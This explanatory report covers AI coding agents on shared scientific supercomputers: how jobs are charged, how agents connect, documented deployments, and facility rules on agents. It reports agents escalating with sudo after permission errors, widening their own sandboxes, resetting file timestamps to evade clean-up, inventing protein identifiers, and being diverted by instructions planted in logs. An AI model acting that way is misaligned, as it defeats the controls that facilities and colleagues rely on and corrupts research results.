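# Safeguards for autonomous AI agents on shared scientific supercomputers

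## What is a shared scientific supercomputer, and how does an AI agent get to act on one?

A shared scientific supercomputer is a large group of linked computers that one organisation runs for researchers from many institutions. In the United States, Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories run several of the largest that are open to outside scientists, including Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne near Chicago, and Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California. Universities also run their own, which are usually smaller. Researchers use these machines for calculations far too large for a desktop computer, such as simulating how the proteins on the surface of HIV move or how plasma behaves in a planned fusion plant. NERSC alone had 10,278 users in fiscal year 2023, according to the DOE Office of Science's *National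 Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC)*.

Some users now delegate part of this work to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), to complete a task. On a supercomputer, it works through a user's account. NERSC tells its users that a coding agent has the same permissions on its systems as they do, and that they remain responsible for every command it runs. What an agent can do therefore depends first on what an ordinary user can do, which is easiest to see by following one piece of work through the machine.

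### One job, from allocation to charge

To get computing time, a research group submits a proposal for a project under a principal investigator, the scientist who leads it. If the proposal succeeds, the project receives an allocation, which is a budget of computing time. Facilities usually count it in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one compute node for one hour. Each node on Frontier has a 64-core processor, 512 gigabytes of memory and accelerators that programs treat as eight separate graphics processors (GPUs).

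The main route to Frontier and Aurora is INCITE, a yearly DOE competition that awards 60 percent of the available time. International panels spend four months reviewing the proposals, and staff at each facility judge whether a group's software is ready for the machine. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF, 2026) reported that the committee received 143 proposals for 2026, for a total of more than 141 million node-hours, and chose 75 projects. Awards included 210,000 node-hours for a project on weather extremes, 1.5 million across three machines for one on radiation-tolerant alloys, and 2.4 million for one in nuclear physics (INCITE, 2026). Other programmes make much smaller awards. For example, NERSC initially offered up to 10,000 GPU node-hours in a 2026 call for AI-for-science projects.

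A member of the project then logs in, normally over SSH, a protocol that provides an encrypted command line on a distant computer. On Frontier, the connection leads to one of 17 login nodes. These are ordinary computers that many people use at once to edit files, compile programs and prepare their work. Heavy calculations belong on the 9,856 compute nodes. Running them on a login node slows it for everyone else, so NERSC limits each person on a Perlmutter login node to 30 gigabytes of memory and 12.5 percent of the processor capacity, and its staff may kill disruptive processes.

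Login nodes and compute nodes read and write the same file system. Frontier's file system, Orion, holds 679 petabytes. According to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, each project has a directory there in which all its members can change files, and OLCF does not back it up. One mistaken command from any member can therefore destroy a colleague's results.

To use compute nodes, the user writes a batch script. This is a text file whose opening lines request resources and whose remaining lines run the program. OLCF's sample script requests 1,024 nodes for one hour and names the project to charge. It then copies an input file into place, starts the simulation and copies the output somewhere safe. The user submits the script with a single command, `sbatch`, and it becomes a job in the hands of the scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to nodes. Frontier and Perlmutter use a scheduler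 named Slurm. Aurora uses PBS, where the command is `qsub`, but ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora* has much the same lines at the top of the script: project, time limit, queue. (ALCF is the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility.)

If those lines don't name a project, NERSC charges the job to the user's default project, which may be the wrong one for someone who belongs to several.

The job then waits in a queue, and nobody needs to be present when it starts. On Frontier, priority grows mainly with time in the queue, but OLCF treats a job of 5,645 nodes or more as if it had already waited eight days. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* describes a "premium" class of service that moves a job closer to the front of the queue for two or four times the normal charge.

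The charge accrues when it runs. NERSC computes it as

charge = hours run × nodes reserved × service-class factor × machine factor

On Perlmutter, the machine factor and the factor for the "regular" class, which most jobs use, are both 1. Two features of this formula will matter for agents. First, the charge covers every node the scheduler set aside, whether or not the program used it, so a job that reserves 100 nodes and computes on one is charged for 100. Second, the charge covers only the time that passed, so a job that stops after half an hour of a one-hour request is charged for half an hour. At OLCF, a job that fails because of an error in the user's program still counts against the allocation like any other.

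Neither facility updates its usage figures immediately. A Frontier job that starts on Tuesday and ends on Wednesday is added to the project's total on Thursday, and NERSC updates its totals once a day, early in the morning. A NERSC project that has used up its allocation can submit jobs only to a free class with the lowest priority. A Frontier project that has exceeded its allocation can keep running jobs, but the scheduler treats them as if they had joined the queue 30 days later than they did, or 365 days later once the project passes 125 percent of its allocation.

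### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a harness, the software around the model that passes it information, runs its commands and applies permission rules. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used harnesses for programming work. Both run in a terminal, which is also where supercomputer users work.

Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of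 tool calls.

Suppose a researcher asks why last night's job failed. The model might first propose `sacct`, the Slurm command that prints a job's accounting record. The harness runs it, and the output shows that the program exited with an error after four minutes. The model then proposes reading the end of the log file, which shows that an input file was missing. A third command finds that file in another directory, a fourth corrects the path in the batch script, and a fifth submits the job again. The researcher could have typed each of these commands, but a program chose them, within seconds, based on whatever text the previous command printed.

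The settings determine how many of those steps a person sees. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before every file edit and shell command. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, terminal sessions in recent versions start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. A researcher who accepts the default may well see the resubmitted job only after it has joined the queue.

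The model usually runs outside the supercomputer. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026), guidance from the University of Southern California's computing centre, explains that the command-line tool runs on the cluster under the user's account, while the model runs in the provider's cloud. At each step, the tool sends the model what it needs, including the user's prompt, the contents of relevant files, differences between file versions, command output and error messages. The tool encrypts what it sends and does not upload the whole project. How long the provider keeps the material depends on the provider and the type of account.

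Bolin writes that Codex keeps no running conversation on OpenAI's servers, so it sends the whole history again with each request. If an agent prints part of an unpublished data set, those lines leave the facility again with each later request until the harness condenses the conversation into a summary. An agent can avoid OpenAI's cloud by using a model that a laboratory hosts, such as those on Argonne's FIRST service.

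### Three ways in

In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs on the cluster. The user logs in and starts Claude Code or Codex in a project directory, and the harness runs commands there. NERSC tells users that they can launch an agent from a login node in most cases, provided that it runs only small programs on that node. The agent can read every file that the user can read, including files that colleagues have shared. The facility also has some influence over the agent because it controls the computer that the harness runs on. CARC, for example, has installed its own rules for both tools on its clusters, which take effect whenever a user starts a session.

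An agent can also run on the user's own computer and reach the cluster over SSH. Claude Code, for example, can run any command its user could run in a terminal, including `ssh`. The commands still execute on a login node with the user's permissions, so the agent could do about as much damage as one running on the cluster. But the harness reads its settings from the laptop, so rules the facility has installed for the cluster's copy of the tool do not apply. The agent can also access both the cluster and whatever else is on the laptop, which may include email and other people's documents.

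The remaining route is a programming interface, a service that takes structured requests from a program and returns structured replies. The agent has no command line on the cluster. Agents4Science's *HPC Job Submission Agent*, a teaching example, gives the agent five tools: submit a job, check its status, fetch its output, list all jobs, and cancel a job. The example only simulates a cluster, but its documentation explains how a working version would connect, either by running the Slurm commands or by sending requests to a web interface such as Globus Compute, a service for running code on remote machines. For some purposes, limiting an agent to these tools is much safer than giving it a full command line. For example, the agent cannot browse the file system from a login node. But it can still submit a script containing any command, which then runs on a compute node as the user.

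An agent in any of these positions can get more tools from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. This is a program that offers actions, such as submitting a job or searching a database, in a standard form that any compatible harness can use.

### A parameter study

In a hypothetical case, a materials scientist has an allocation of 50,000 node-hours on Perlmutter and wants to know how a family of alloys behaves at different compositions and temperatures. This calls for a parameter study, which repeats the same simulation with different inputs. Each run needs 64 nodes for 12 hours. The scientist asks an agent to prepare the inputs, submit the jobs, deal with failures and tabulate the results.

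One job uses 64 × 12 = 768 node-hours. Perlmutter's discount for big jobs does not apply, because it begins at 128 GPU nodes or 256 CPU nodes. The allocation covers 65 jobs, which use 49,920 node-hours and leave 80, too few for another. Although the project is small by INCITE standards, this is the scientist's whole budget, and ten jobs run with an unnoticed wrong setting would use up about 15 percent of it.

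The same request would meet different limits on different machines. Perlmutter's regular class allows jobs of up to 48 hours and as many as 5,000 submitted jobs, with no stated cap on how many run together, so the agent could queue all 65 within a minute. Frontier's ordinary queue stops a 64-node job after two hours. Its separate queue for long, small jobs would accept this one but runs only one per user at a time, so all 65 would take more than 32 days. On Aurora, a 64-node job fits neither the main production queue, which starts at 256 nodes, nor the queue for small, long jobs, which ends at 16. OLCF and ALCF wrote these limits to share the machines among human users, but the limits would also constrain an agent.

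Safeguards for the scientist's agent need to protect four things. The first is other users' service, because the agent can slow the work of hundreds of people if it tests the simulation on a login node. The second is the allocation, which 65 jobs with a faulty input file would drain just as 65 correct jobs would. The third is the data, both the files that the agent can overwrite in the project's directory and the contents that it sends to a company's cloud. The fourth is the correctness of the results, because Slurm marks a job as completed when the program exits without an error code, even if the simulation's input file had the wrong temperature.

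## What are agents already doing on these machines?

The materials scientist in that example is hypothetical, but many researchers do give agents this kind of work. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many did so on a research cluster at Harvard with more than 1,740 compute nodes and 2,000 GPUs. Between 7 July and 1 August 2026, 1,611 people submitted about 7.1 million jobs there. People who ran coding agents made up 19.5 percent of the users observed but accounted for 55.8 percent of the jobs and 42.7 percent of the GPU time.

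The team identified agents by sampling the programs running on login nodes and looking for commands that a known harness had started. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. After a job, agents took a median of 16 minutes to inspect the outcome, edit something and submit again, compared with 30 minutes for people. Agents also cancelled 10.3 percent of their jobs, mostly to resubmit a changed version, while people cancelled 2.3 percent.

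The 55.8 percent is a rough estimate of what agents themselves submitted. It may include jobs that agent users submitted by hand, and the method would probably miss an agent that runs on a laptop and connects over SSH. Early adopters may also have been heavy users before they had agents. Even so, agents are clearly a large part of this cluster's everyday load.

The Harvard figures don't reveal how closely anyone was watching. For safeguards that matters a great deal, so it is useful to sort deployments by what the person still does:

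- **Advice:** the agent drafts a script or explains an error, and the person runs every command.
- **Approved actions:** the agent proposes each action and waits for a yes.
- **Bounded unattended work:** a person sets the task and its limits, and the agent carries it out without asking again.
- **Open-ended unattended work:** the agent also decides what to compute next.

### Advice and approved actions

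Some centres already offer advice from agents as part of their service. *Hello Computer Agentic AI* (Lentner, 2026) describes how Purdue University gives agents on its clusters a file of local information and tools for looking up storage, queues and documentation. Purdue tells users to check generated commands before trusting them, and to file a support ticket when an agent writes a bad batch script.

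Such checks are needed because a model may be accurate about Slurm or PBS in general and still get the details of a particular machine wrong. In an August 2026 training course at Argonne, participants asked an agent to write a batch script for Polaris, another of the laboratory's supercomputers. They then discussed whether the script had the right queue, project and node count, or contained made-up details about the site.

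A production system at Oak Ridge requires a person's approval before some of its computing. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a greenhouse laboratory where a conveyor carries plants past cameras day and night. For a 40-day study of how plants respond to nickel, biologists could ask an agent questions in a chat window, such as which five plants had the greatest leaf area. The agent runs on a cloud service and answers most questions by writing and running analysis code on data that Frontier has already processed, and nobody approves that code before it runs.

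When a question needs new image analysis, the agent asks the biologist for details until it has a complete plan, which the biologist confirms before any computing starts. A second program, on a Frontier login node, then finds the images and sends the work to compute nodes. Rosendo and colleagues call this program an agent too, but it seems to follow fixed logic, so the language model never gets a command line on Frontier. Approving a whole plan is less work for the biologist than approving each command, but it also gives the biologist less control.

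The system replaced about twelve hours of manual analysis with queries that take seconds to minutes. Much of the time saved comes from an ordinary automated pipeline. It processes new images every hour, with about 2,000 model runs a day, so the measurements usually exist before anyone asks for them.

An earlier Oak Ridge design was meant to have agents coordinate the laboratory's supercomputers with its 3D-printing facility and adjust printing experiments in near real time as results came in. *AI Agents for Enabling Autonomous Experiments* (2025) tested the design with a simulated printing facility, so no agent's decision reached a real printer. The design remains a prototype, and the reported reduction in coordination effort comes from the simulation.

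### Bounded unattended work

Several groups have let agents complete a set task on a production supercomputer without approval along the way. Most were researchers testing their own software, which is weaker evidence than routine use by other scientists.

In *Connecting Large Language Model Agent to High Performance Computing Resource*, Ma, Brace and colleagues (2025) connected an agent to the Polaris supercomputer and asked it to download a protein's structure and run 100 short simulations of it at a given temperature. The model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, chose which tools to call and filled in the protein, temperature, duration and number of runs. The researchers had already fixed the job's size at 25 nodes. The job waited in the queue for about 265 minutes, then finished the simulations in about three minutes, using little more than one node-hour.

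In an earlier version, the model had to call the simulation tool once per run. When the researchers asked for 100 simulations, it made only 24 calls, an error that is easy to overlook. They fixed this by changing the tool so that the model passed the number 100 once and ordinary code launched the runs.

In a workstation test, Ma and colleagues asked for eight structures of lysozyme, an enzyme, but the search tool returned only five results. The model invented identifiers to complete the list. Some belonged to other proteins, including one from sugar beet, and the simulations ran anyway. The workflow did not pause for a person to check the list, and the team left human review to future work.

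*Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (Pham, Tummalapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger test on Aurora, a search for porous crystals that could harvest water from air. The researchers specified the database, temperature, humidity levels and length of each simulation, and asked for the best 20 percent of the materials. One agent divided up the work, others launched the simulations, and another ranked the results. The largest run of this kind screened 2,304 materials on 256 nodes without human intervention. At the reported run times of 5,500 to 8,000 seconds, it used roughly 390 to 570 node-hours.

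In tests by Pham and colleagues, 21 of 25 runs (84 percent) succeeded. The other four stopped because the model gave a tool invalid arguments, and the team restarted them from the original request. The team measured how often runs finished and how well the work spread across the machine. They did not try to establish which material is best, so the success rate is weak evidence about whether the agents' scientific conclusions were right.

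People have also given agents the task of installing software. Supercomputer centres maintain thousands of software modules, and staff often have to compile and configure each one for the local machine. Sean Mondesire and colleagues at the University of Central Florida (UCF) built a multi-agent system that compiles and installs packages and resolves errors. It succeeded on 97 percent of more than 200 commonly used packages, according to UCF's *AI Driven Software Solution Wins Best Paper Award at Computing Conference*. The work suits unattended agents because compilers report many mistakes. Mondesire describes the system as something that computing centres could adopt, so the figure is best read as a research result. The figure also doesn't show how often a person stepped in.

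Trinity, developed at Argonne, is one of two newer services that aim to make unattended jobs routine. It gives scientists one chat interface to machines at Argonne, NERSC and Oak Ridge. In an example from *Agentic Tools Part 1* (Huihuo Zheng, 2026), a scientist asks for a four-node simulation on Polaris and asks to be told when it is done. Trinity writes the script, submits it and reports 42 minutes later that the job has finished. The agent uses its owner's access tokens, and the owner sets a budget.

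According to the slides, Trinity has run more than 600 "autonomous campaigns" on 13 DOE systems. This is the developer's own count, and the same slide also lists "600+ jobs", so a campaign may be just a single job. Zheng was still inviting people to test Trinity in August 2026.

The other service, *Diamond Agent* (2026), manages jobs for coding agents across four production supercomputers. The user specifies the resources a task may need, or has an AI assistant draft the specification. The service uses fixed rules to check that a machine can run the job and that the user has enough credit. It then submits the job, makes limited changes if needed, and lets the coding agent continue when there is something to act on. Its developers compared ways of submitting work in an 83-job experiment.

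A facility doesn't need to install anything for agents to use its machines. In *ASCEND*, Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) ran an agent on a researcher's laptop and connected it over SSH to university clusters and a GPU workstation. The researcher logs in once with a password and a second factor, and the agent can then reuse the connection for eight hours.

In one case, the agent submitted a job with a deliberately planted fault, diagnosed the failure, repaired the code and submitted it again. In another, it rewrote a 12,693-line geophysics program to run in parallel, which cut the run time from about twelve hours to about two. The output had to match the original bit for bit, and this requirement exposed two errors in the published program, one of which had been silently deleting cells at the front of the simulated flow.

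These results are impressive, but it is hard to say how autonomously the agent worked. Liu and colleagues supervised it and did not keep its transcripts. They acknowledge that nobody can now verify how often a person intervened or who made a particular repair.

### Open-ended unattended work

The best evidence for open-ended work in production again comes from Harvard. Some agents there edited manuscripts between job submissions and launched follow-up computations as new results arrived. Agents also worked through nights and weekends. The median agent process was 7.5 days old, compared with 3.6 days for processes that people had started.

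A process can be a week old without having worked unattended all week, because its user may have left the session open and idle or returned to it every morning. Zheng and colleagues did not count approvals, so their data don't show whether an agent chose its own next experiment or its user had just told it what to run.

Open-ended work therefore probably happens on production machines, but there is no documented case with a record of the goal, the agent's choices and each human intervention. The other three levels are better documented. Advice and plan approval are in production use, while detailed accounts of bounded unattended work mostly come from developers' own tests on production machines.

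### What Livermore is building

Some laboratories are adding services designed for agents. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a slide deck from April 2026, describes the plans and services of the computing centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. These include MCP connections to two schedulers, Slurm and Flux. Livermore researchers also use Flux in their own experiments.

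The same slide includes a "Genesis Mission Agent Container". A container packages a program with the software it needs. Livermore's is part of a persistent environment where users' services can run and communicate with the centre's systems, so an agent would not need someone to keep a terminal open.

Agents also need a model and a way to log in. Livermore hosts open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and doesn't charge its users for them. It also offers commercial models, with $500 a year for each user. A system called Wormhole issues tokens that let automated programs reach services across the laboratory's network boundaries. The slides also include Codex in a sandbox for programming.

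Westlund marks some services as planned or in limited use but gives no status for the scheduler connections or the agent container, so readers can't assume these last two are live.

Livermore researchers have tested some of the underlying ideas in Amazon's cloud. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) used agents based on Google's Gemini models to run scientific programs on one to five nodes. The agents chose problem sizes, fixed errors and increased the number of nodes, but they monitored jobs inefficiently, often waiting a fixed time when they could have subscribed to notifications.

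The researchers also had an agent translate 1,000 job scripts into Flux's format. The translations were highly accurate, and the most common mistake was in the options that tie parts of a program to particular processor cores. In a genetics test, an agent wrote and ran a whole workflow from a stated goal. Of the 20 runs attempted, 19 finished, and 18 of those matched an expert's results.

Staff interest is growing too. In July 2026, nearly 100 Livermore students, mentors and staff attended a clinic on AI agents, along with participants from seven other DOE laboratories and sites (LLNL, 2026).

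### The Genesis Mission

Much of this activity now falls under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. DOE leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission's central project is the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data sets, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

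The executive order calls for the platform to provide AI agents for tasks such as evaluating experimental results and automating workflows. It also directs the Energy Secretary to run the platform in line with classification rules, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity standards.

The Genesis Mission grew quickly in its first year. At a summit in July 2026, DOE announced the first 278 projects, and a White House official put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). By then, a consortium around the mission had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities.

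In October, the Department of Energy (DOE) announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million and six new first-phase projects under its Genesis Mission. The mission's first-year total was then 297 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

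Only some of the projects involve agents, but a few would give AI considerable control. One, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will develop a shared system to design and run particle accelerators autonomously. Another, led by the University of California, Irvine, will use multiple agents to help manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. The mission's national challenges also include creating autonomous laboratories. The awards don't show that any such system is running yet.

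The Oak Ridge plant study shows more clearly what exists now. It used five of the mission's services: cloud hosting for the chat agent, a catalogue of trained models, a gateway to language models, shared data storage, and a system that records how results were produced. The platform does not yet host agents on the supercomputers themselves. Rosendo and colleagues say this is deliberate, partly because hosting agents there would require the platform to follow each facility's operating policy.

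## What do facility rules say about agents?

Facilities' operating policies differ widely, and most of the ones that users formally accept predate agents. *SC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a storage company employee's account of the year's main supercomputing conference, describes centres caught off guard when users began running Claude Code and Codex on their own. According to Lockwood, some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared, while some mid-sized centres, whose users tend to be less experienced, had dealt with agents the most. The published rules fit that pattern, since the most detailed ones come from universities.

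Every user accepts a general agreement before getting an account. Some facilities have added pages about agents, but most of these pages offer advice rather than binding rules. An agent's user therefore often has to work out how an old rule about people applies to a program.

### Rules written for people

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) is the clearest case because it has only the general rules. Principal investigators and users must accept its *Computing Policy* to get access to Frontier. The policy's version number, 12.10, probably means October 2012, and OLCF was still using that version in June 2026. OLCF's policy guide doesn't mention agents, and the facility does not appear to have published a rule on them anywhere else.

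OLCF limits users to work within the scope of their approved project. The scientist who wrote the proposal knows what that scope covers, but the agent may never have read the proposal. Suppose the materials scientist's agent finishes the alloys early and then simulates a promising ceramic. Each job would run normally, but the work could still break the rule. A more ordinary breach would be a batch script that doesn't name a project, because the research may then use the allocation of the user's default project instead of its own.

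The ban on shared accounts is harder to apply to agents. At Oak Ridge, an account is for the exclusive use of the person named in the application, and OLCF disables it if more than one person is using it. An agent is not a second person, so this wording probably doesn't rule out agents, though a strict reader could argue that "exclusive" does. Argonne's terms are much more recent. ALCF's *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory's Information Technology Access Agreement* (2026), dated 18 May, prohibits group accounts and the sharing of accounts or passcode tokens, but does not mention software that acts for a user.

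ACCESS, the programme that gives US researchers time on many university supercomputers, seems to permit an agent to use an account if the account holder starts it. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids users to let "any other person, nor automated processes not initiated by you" use their accounts. An earlier version ruled out only other people.

The clause on who initiates an agent leaves two cases open. If an agent started by the account holder starts a second agent overnight, it is unclear whether the account holder initiated the second one. If a malicious instruction in a log file diverts the agent, the clause is still satisfied because the account holder started it, even though the agent is now following someone else's instructions. Login checks don't help here because, as *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) points out, they cannot show whether a permitted command came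 from the user's request or from a poisoned log.

The rule against getting round access controls applies more directly. OLCF prohibits users from circumventing controls to do things they are not authorised to do, and ACCESS has a similar ban. On the Harvard cluster, Zheng and colleagues saw agents respond to permission errors by retrying the command under `sudo`, which asks for administrator rights, or by widening their own sandboxes. Some agents also updated the timestamps on old files to stop the cluster's automatic clean-up from deleting them. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) conduct rules, updated in July 2026, specifically prohibit this, at least when it is deliberate.

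Some rules at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) depend on the user's intent, which makes them hard to apply to agents. Users may not "intentionally" modify or delete information without authorisation, "intentionally" introduce malicious software, or "deliberately" interfere with other users. If an agent deletes a colleague's directory while tidying up, its user did not intend the deletion. OLCF also holds users accountable for their actions, so it could still suspend the account, but the policy doesn't specify whether an agent's action counts as the user's.

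NERSC's 2019 general policy applies the same qualification to deleting data but not to disrupting service. Users may not use NERSC resources to interfere with the availability of any service, so an agent that floods the scheduler with status requests could put its user in breach by accident. NERSC's newer advice on agents also makes users responsible for everything done "by or through the agent", which leaves little doubt that an agent's actions count as the user's.

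At Argonne, a project's principal investigator or a delegate must oversee all of the project's users and make sure that they follow the rules. ACCESS expects its investigators to vet each person they add and to ensure that the project's users comply. Both rules depend on investigators knowing who is using the allocation. But neither Argonne's addendum nor the ACCESS policy requires a student with an approved account to tell anyone about starting an agent, so the investigator may first learn of it from an unexpected drop in the project's balance.

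### What the newer rules allow

Of the seven facilities compared below, only the University of Arizona has a formal policy devoted to agents, the *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*. The university's *Agentic AI* gives a shorter statement of the rules. Arizona treats anything an AI tool does under a researcher's account as the researcher's own action, which settles the question that Oak Ridge leaves open.

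The pages from five other facilities are guidance. They are NERSC's advice, ALCF's *AI Guidance*, LUMI's *AI agent guide*, NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, and recommendations from the Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. LUMI is a supercomputer in Finland that several European countries share, and NSF NCAR is the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado.

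*Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, from Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, falls between advice and binding rules. It calls its contents etiquette but words some of them as requirements and ties them to the university's binding use policy.

| Facility and status | Are agents allowed? | May they submit jobs unattended? | Where may they run? | Who is responsible? | What does the facility enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
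| University of Arizona (policy) | Yes, with explicit approval of their actions | No | No heavy work on login nodes | User | Staff may end agents and their jobs immediately, and restrict access after repeated or serious violations |
| NERSC (guidance) | Yes, as user-directed assistants | No explicit rule | Usually login nodes, for small programs | User | Some system-wide safeguards |
| ALCF (guidance) | Yes, but staff give no support | No explicit rule | Compute nodes recommended | Not stated for agents; investigator oversees all users | Fixed limit on each user's tasks on login nodes |
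| LUMI (guidance) | Yes | No explicit ban; users should monitor actively and avoid running more than one agent | LUMI or the user's own workstation | User | Staff may end disruptive processes |
| NSF NCAR (guidance) | Yes | No; users should approve job scripts first | Login nodes for light use | User | Nothing specific to agents |
| RCAC, Purdue (rules of conduct) | Yes | Apparently yes, with a time limit on each job | Login nodes for light use, or the user's computer | User | Staff may stop disruptive agents without notice |
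| CHTC, Wisconsin (guidance) | Yes, to prepare and troubleshoot jobs | Not for long periods | Login nodes for light use | User | Nothing specific to agents |

Arizona's ban covers any agent that acts repeatedly, without a human approving each action, until it reaches a goal set by the user. Arizona's examples include changing code, running it and trying again; resubmitting jobs based on earlier results; and directing subagents, which are agents started by the first one. Most of the bounded unattended work in the previous section would break this rule, including the 2,304-material screening on Aurora. Researchers at Arizona can still train models, run chatbots on compute nodes and use coding assistants under supervision.

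NERSC takes nearly the opposite view of subagents. It describes them as a way to keep complicated work organised, provided that each has a narrow task and only the tools it needs. NERSC also writes that "the goal is not to let a model operate unsupervised", but it doesn't ask for a person's approval at every step. Its recommended settings differ between harnesses. *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* favours the manual mode, in which the user approves each change. *Getting started with Codex on Perlmutter* recommends a preset that lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask before leaving it.

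Purdue's RCAC is the most permissive of the seven on job submission. It tells users to have their agents submit real work through Slurm, with an explicit time limit and the correct account. It asks for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or changing permissions on shared directories. NCAR, by contrast, tells users never to turn on an automatic mode on its shared systems, partly because a person who reads each command might catch a runaway submission loop before it starts.

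The facilities also disagree about whether agents may run on login nodes. NERSC and NCAR accept light use there, while Stanford recommends against it and suggests an interactive session for anything more than light processes. Others forbid it. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start the assistant inside a Slurm job on a compute node, and TACC restricts all AI-assisted work to compute nodes.

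Besides affecting the speed of the login node, a rule about where agents run can limit unattended work, even if the rule doesn't mention it. An agent that runs inside a job stops when the job reaches its time limit, and the project is charged for the node even while the agent waits for a reply from its model. On Harvard's login nodes, by contrast, the median agent process was more than a week old.

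Whether a facility's page is binding has little to do with how hard its rules are to break. Argonne's page is only guidance, but the operating system enforces the limit it describes by blocking new tasks once a user has too many on a login node. Arizona's policy is binding, but staff can stop an unattended agent only after someone notices it.

ALCF also warns that if an agent on a login node repeatedly fails to connect to another Argonne system, that system may block the whole login node until someone with the right access removes the block. Other people's connections from that node would presumably fail as well. It is not obvious that any approval rule would prevent such a block.

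Several of these pages are still changing. CHTC labelled its recommendations a first draft in June 2026 and had removed the label by the end of November. LUMI reserves the right to impose stricter rules if the system becomes unstable. Harvard's computing group, FASRC, currently asks account holders to monitor their agents and limit how many they run on login nodes, and warns that it may introduce automatic controls if agents become disruptive. NERSC has started to deploy safeguards across Perlmutter, but they do not apply to an agent that connects from a laptop by running `ssh` itself.

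### Whose computer holds the key?

LUMI's guide is unusually precise about that last arrangement. LUMI's binding terms of use prohibit users from sharing their credentials or letting another party use them to reach LUMI. Under the guide, whether an agent breaks this rule depends on who controls the computer it runs on.

A researcher may run an agent on their own workstation, where their SSH keys are already stored, and let it work on LUMI, but they may not give a key to an agent inside a web chatbot or a cloud programming service such as Replit. They also may not start an MCP server on LUMI and let the web chatbot send commands through it, even though the chatbot would never see the key. An agent on the researcher's workstation may use such a server.

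The two kinds of agent differ in who controls the harness. In both cases, the model chooses the commands and usually runs in a company's cloud. When the harness runs on a workstation, the researcher can inspect its settings, close the session and delete the key. With a hosted agent, the researcher relies on the company for all of this, and a single break-in at the company could expose the keys of many LUMI users. LUMI doesn't give these reasons, but they make control of the harness a sensible basis for the distinction.

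LUMI's rule is about who holds the credentials, so it permits running the harness on a laptop. NERSC discourages this because its safeguards don't cover a harness there. It recommends desktop apps that show the conversation on the laptop but run the harness on Perlmutter. Purdue's RCAC publishes instructions for both set-ups, as part of a collection of agent tools and settings that it still describes as prototypes.

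LUMI's guide is harder to apply to a service such as Trinity, the Argonne project that submits jobs with its owner's access tokens. If another laboratory hosts the service, the user does not control the computer it runs on. Read literally, the guide would prohibit such a service, even though a national laboratory is a very different host from a consumer website.

Keeping the key at home also doesn't protect the files. In a table of common problems adapted from *AI Agents on HPC*, Aalto Scientific Computing's guide for a Finnish university's cluster, LUMI warns that agents can overwrite or delete files without confirmation and that its file systems are not backed up. LUMI advises users to run the agent in a container that exposes only the files the agent needs, and to keep backups or use version control.

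LUMI also advises users to ask the agent which Git commands to run and then type them themselves. Many researchers use Git, a version-control program, to recover earlier copies of their code, but some Git commands destroy work. Zheng and colleagues counted 1,726 uses by agents of two commands that discard unsaved changes or delete untracked files. That was an average of 8.3 for each user whose agent ran them, compared with 4.5 for each person who ran them by hand. Most of these uses may have been sensible, but a researcher who relies on Git to recover work has good reason not to let an agent run it.

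On confidentiality, the table covers two kinds of leak. The agent may send anything it reads, including passwords, to the company that runs the model. Some of it may also reach other users of the same node, because agents often put short programs directly on the command line, which those users may be able to read. LUMI tells users never to process sensitive data with an agent and to use synthetic data instead. The second kind of leak is common enough to take seriously. At Harvard, Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed API keys (the secret codes that give programs access to paid services) in about three weeks.

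Some facilities' rules for agents depend on the data involved. The University of Utah's computing centre (CHPC) installs Claude Code and Codex for its users but allows third-party agents only in its general environment, not its protected one. ACCESS prohibits uploading allocation proposals to unapproved AI tools, although its policy does not otherwise mention language models. An agent started in a directory that contains a draft proposal could break that rule just by reading the file.

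### Should facilities ban unattended agents?

Arizona justifies its ban by saying that agents' actions are hard to predict and hard to reconstruct afterwards. It also argues that agents may bypass their safeguards, so instructions in a prompt do not count as human oversight.

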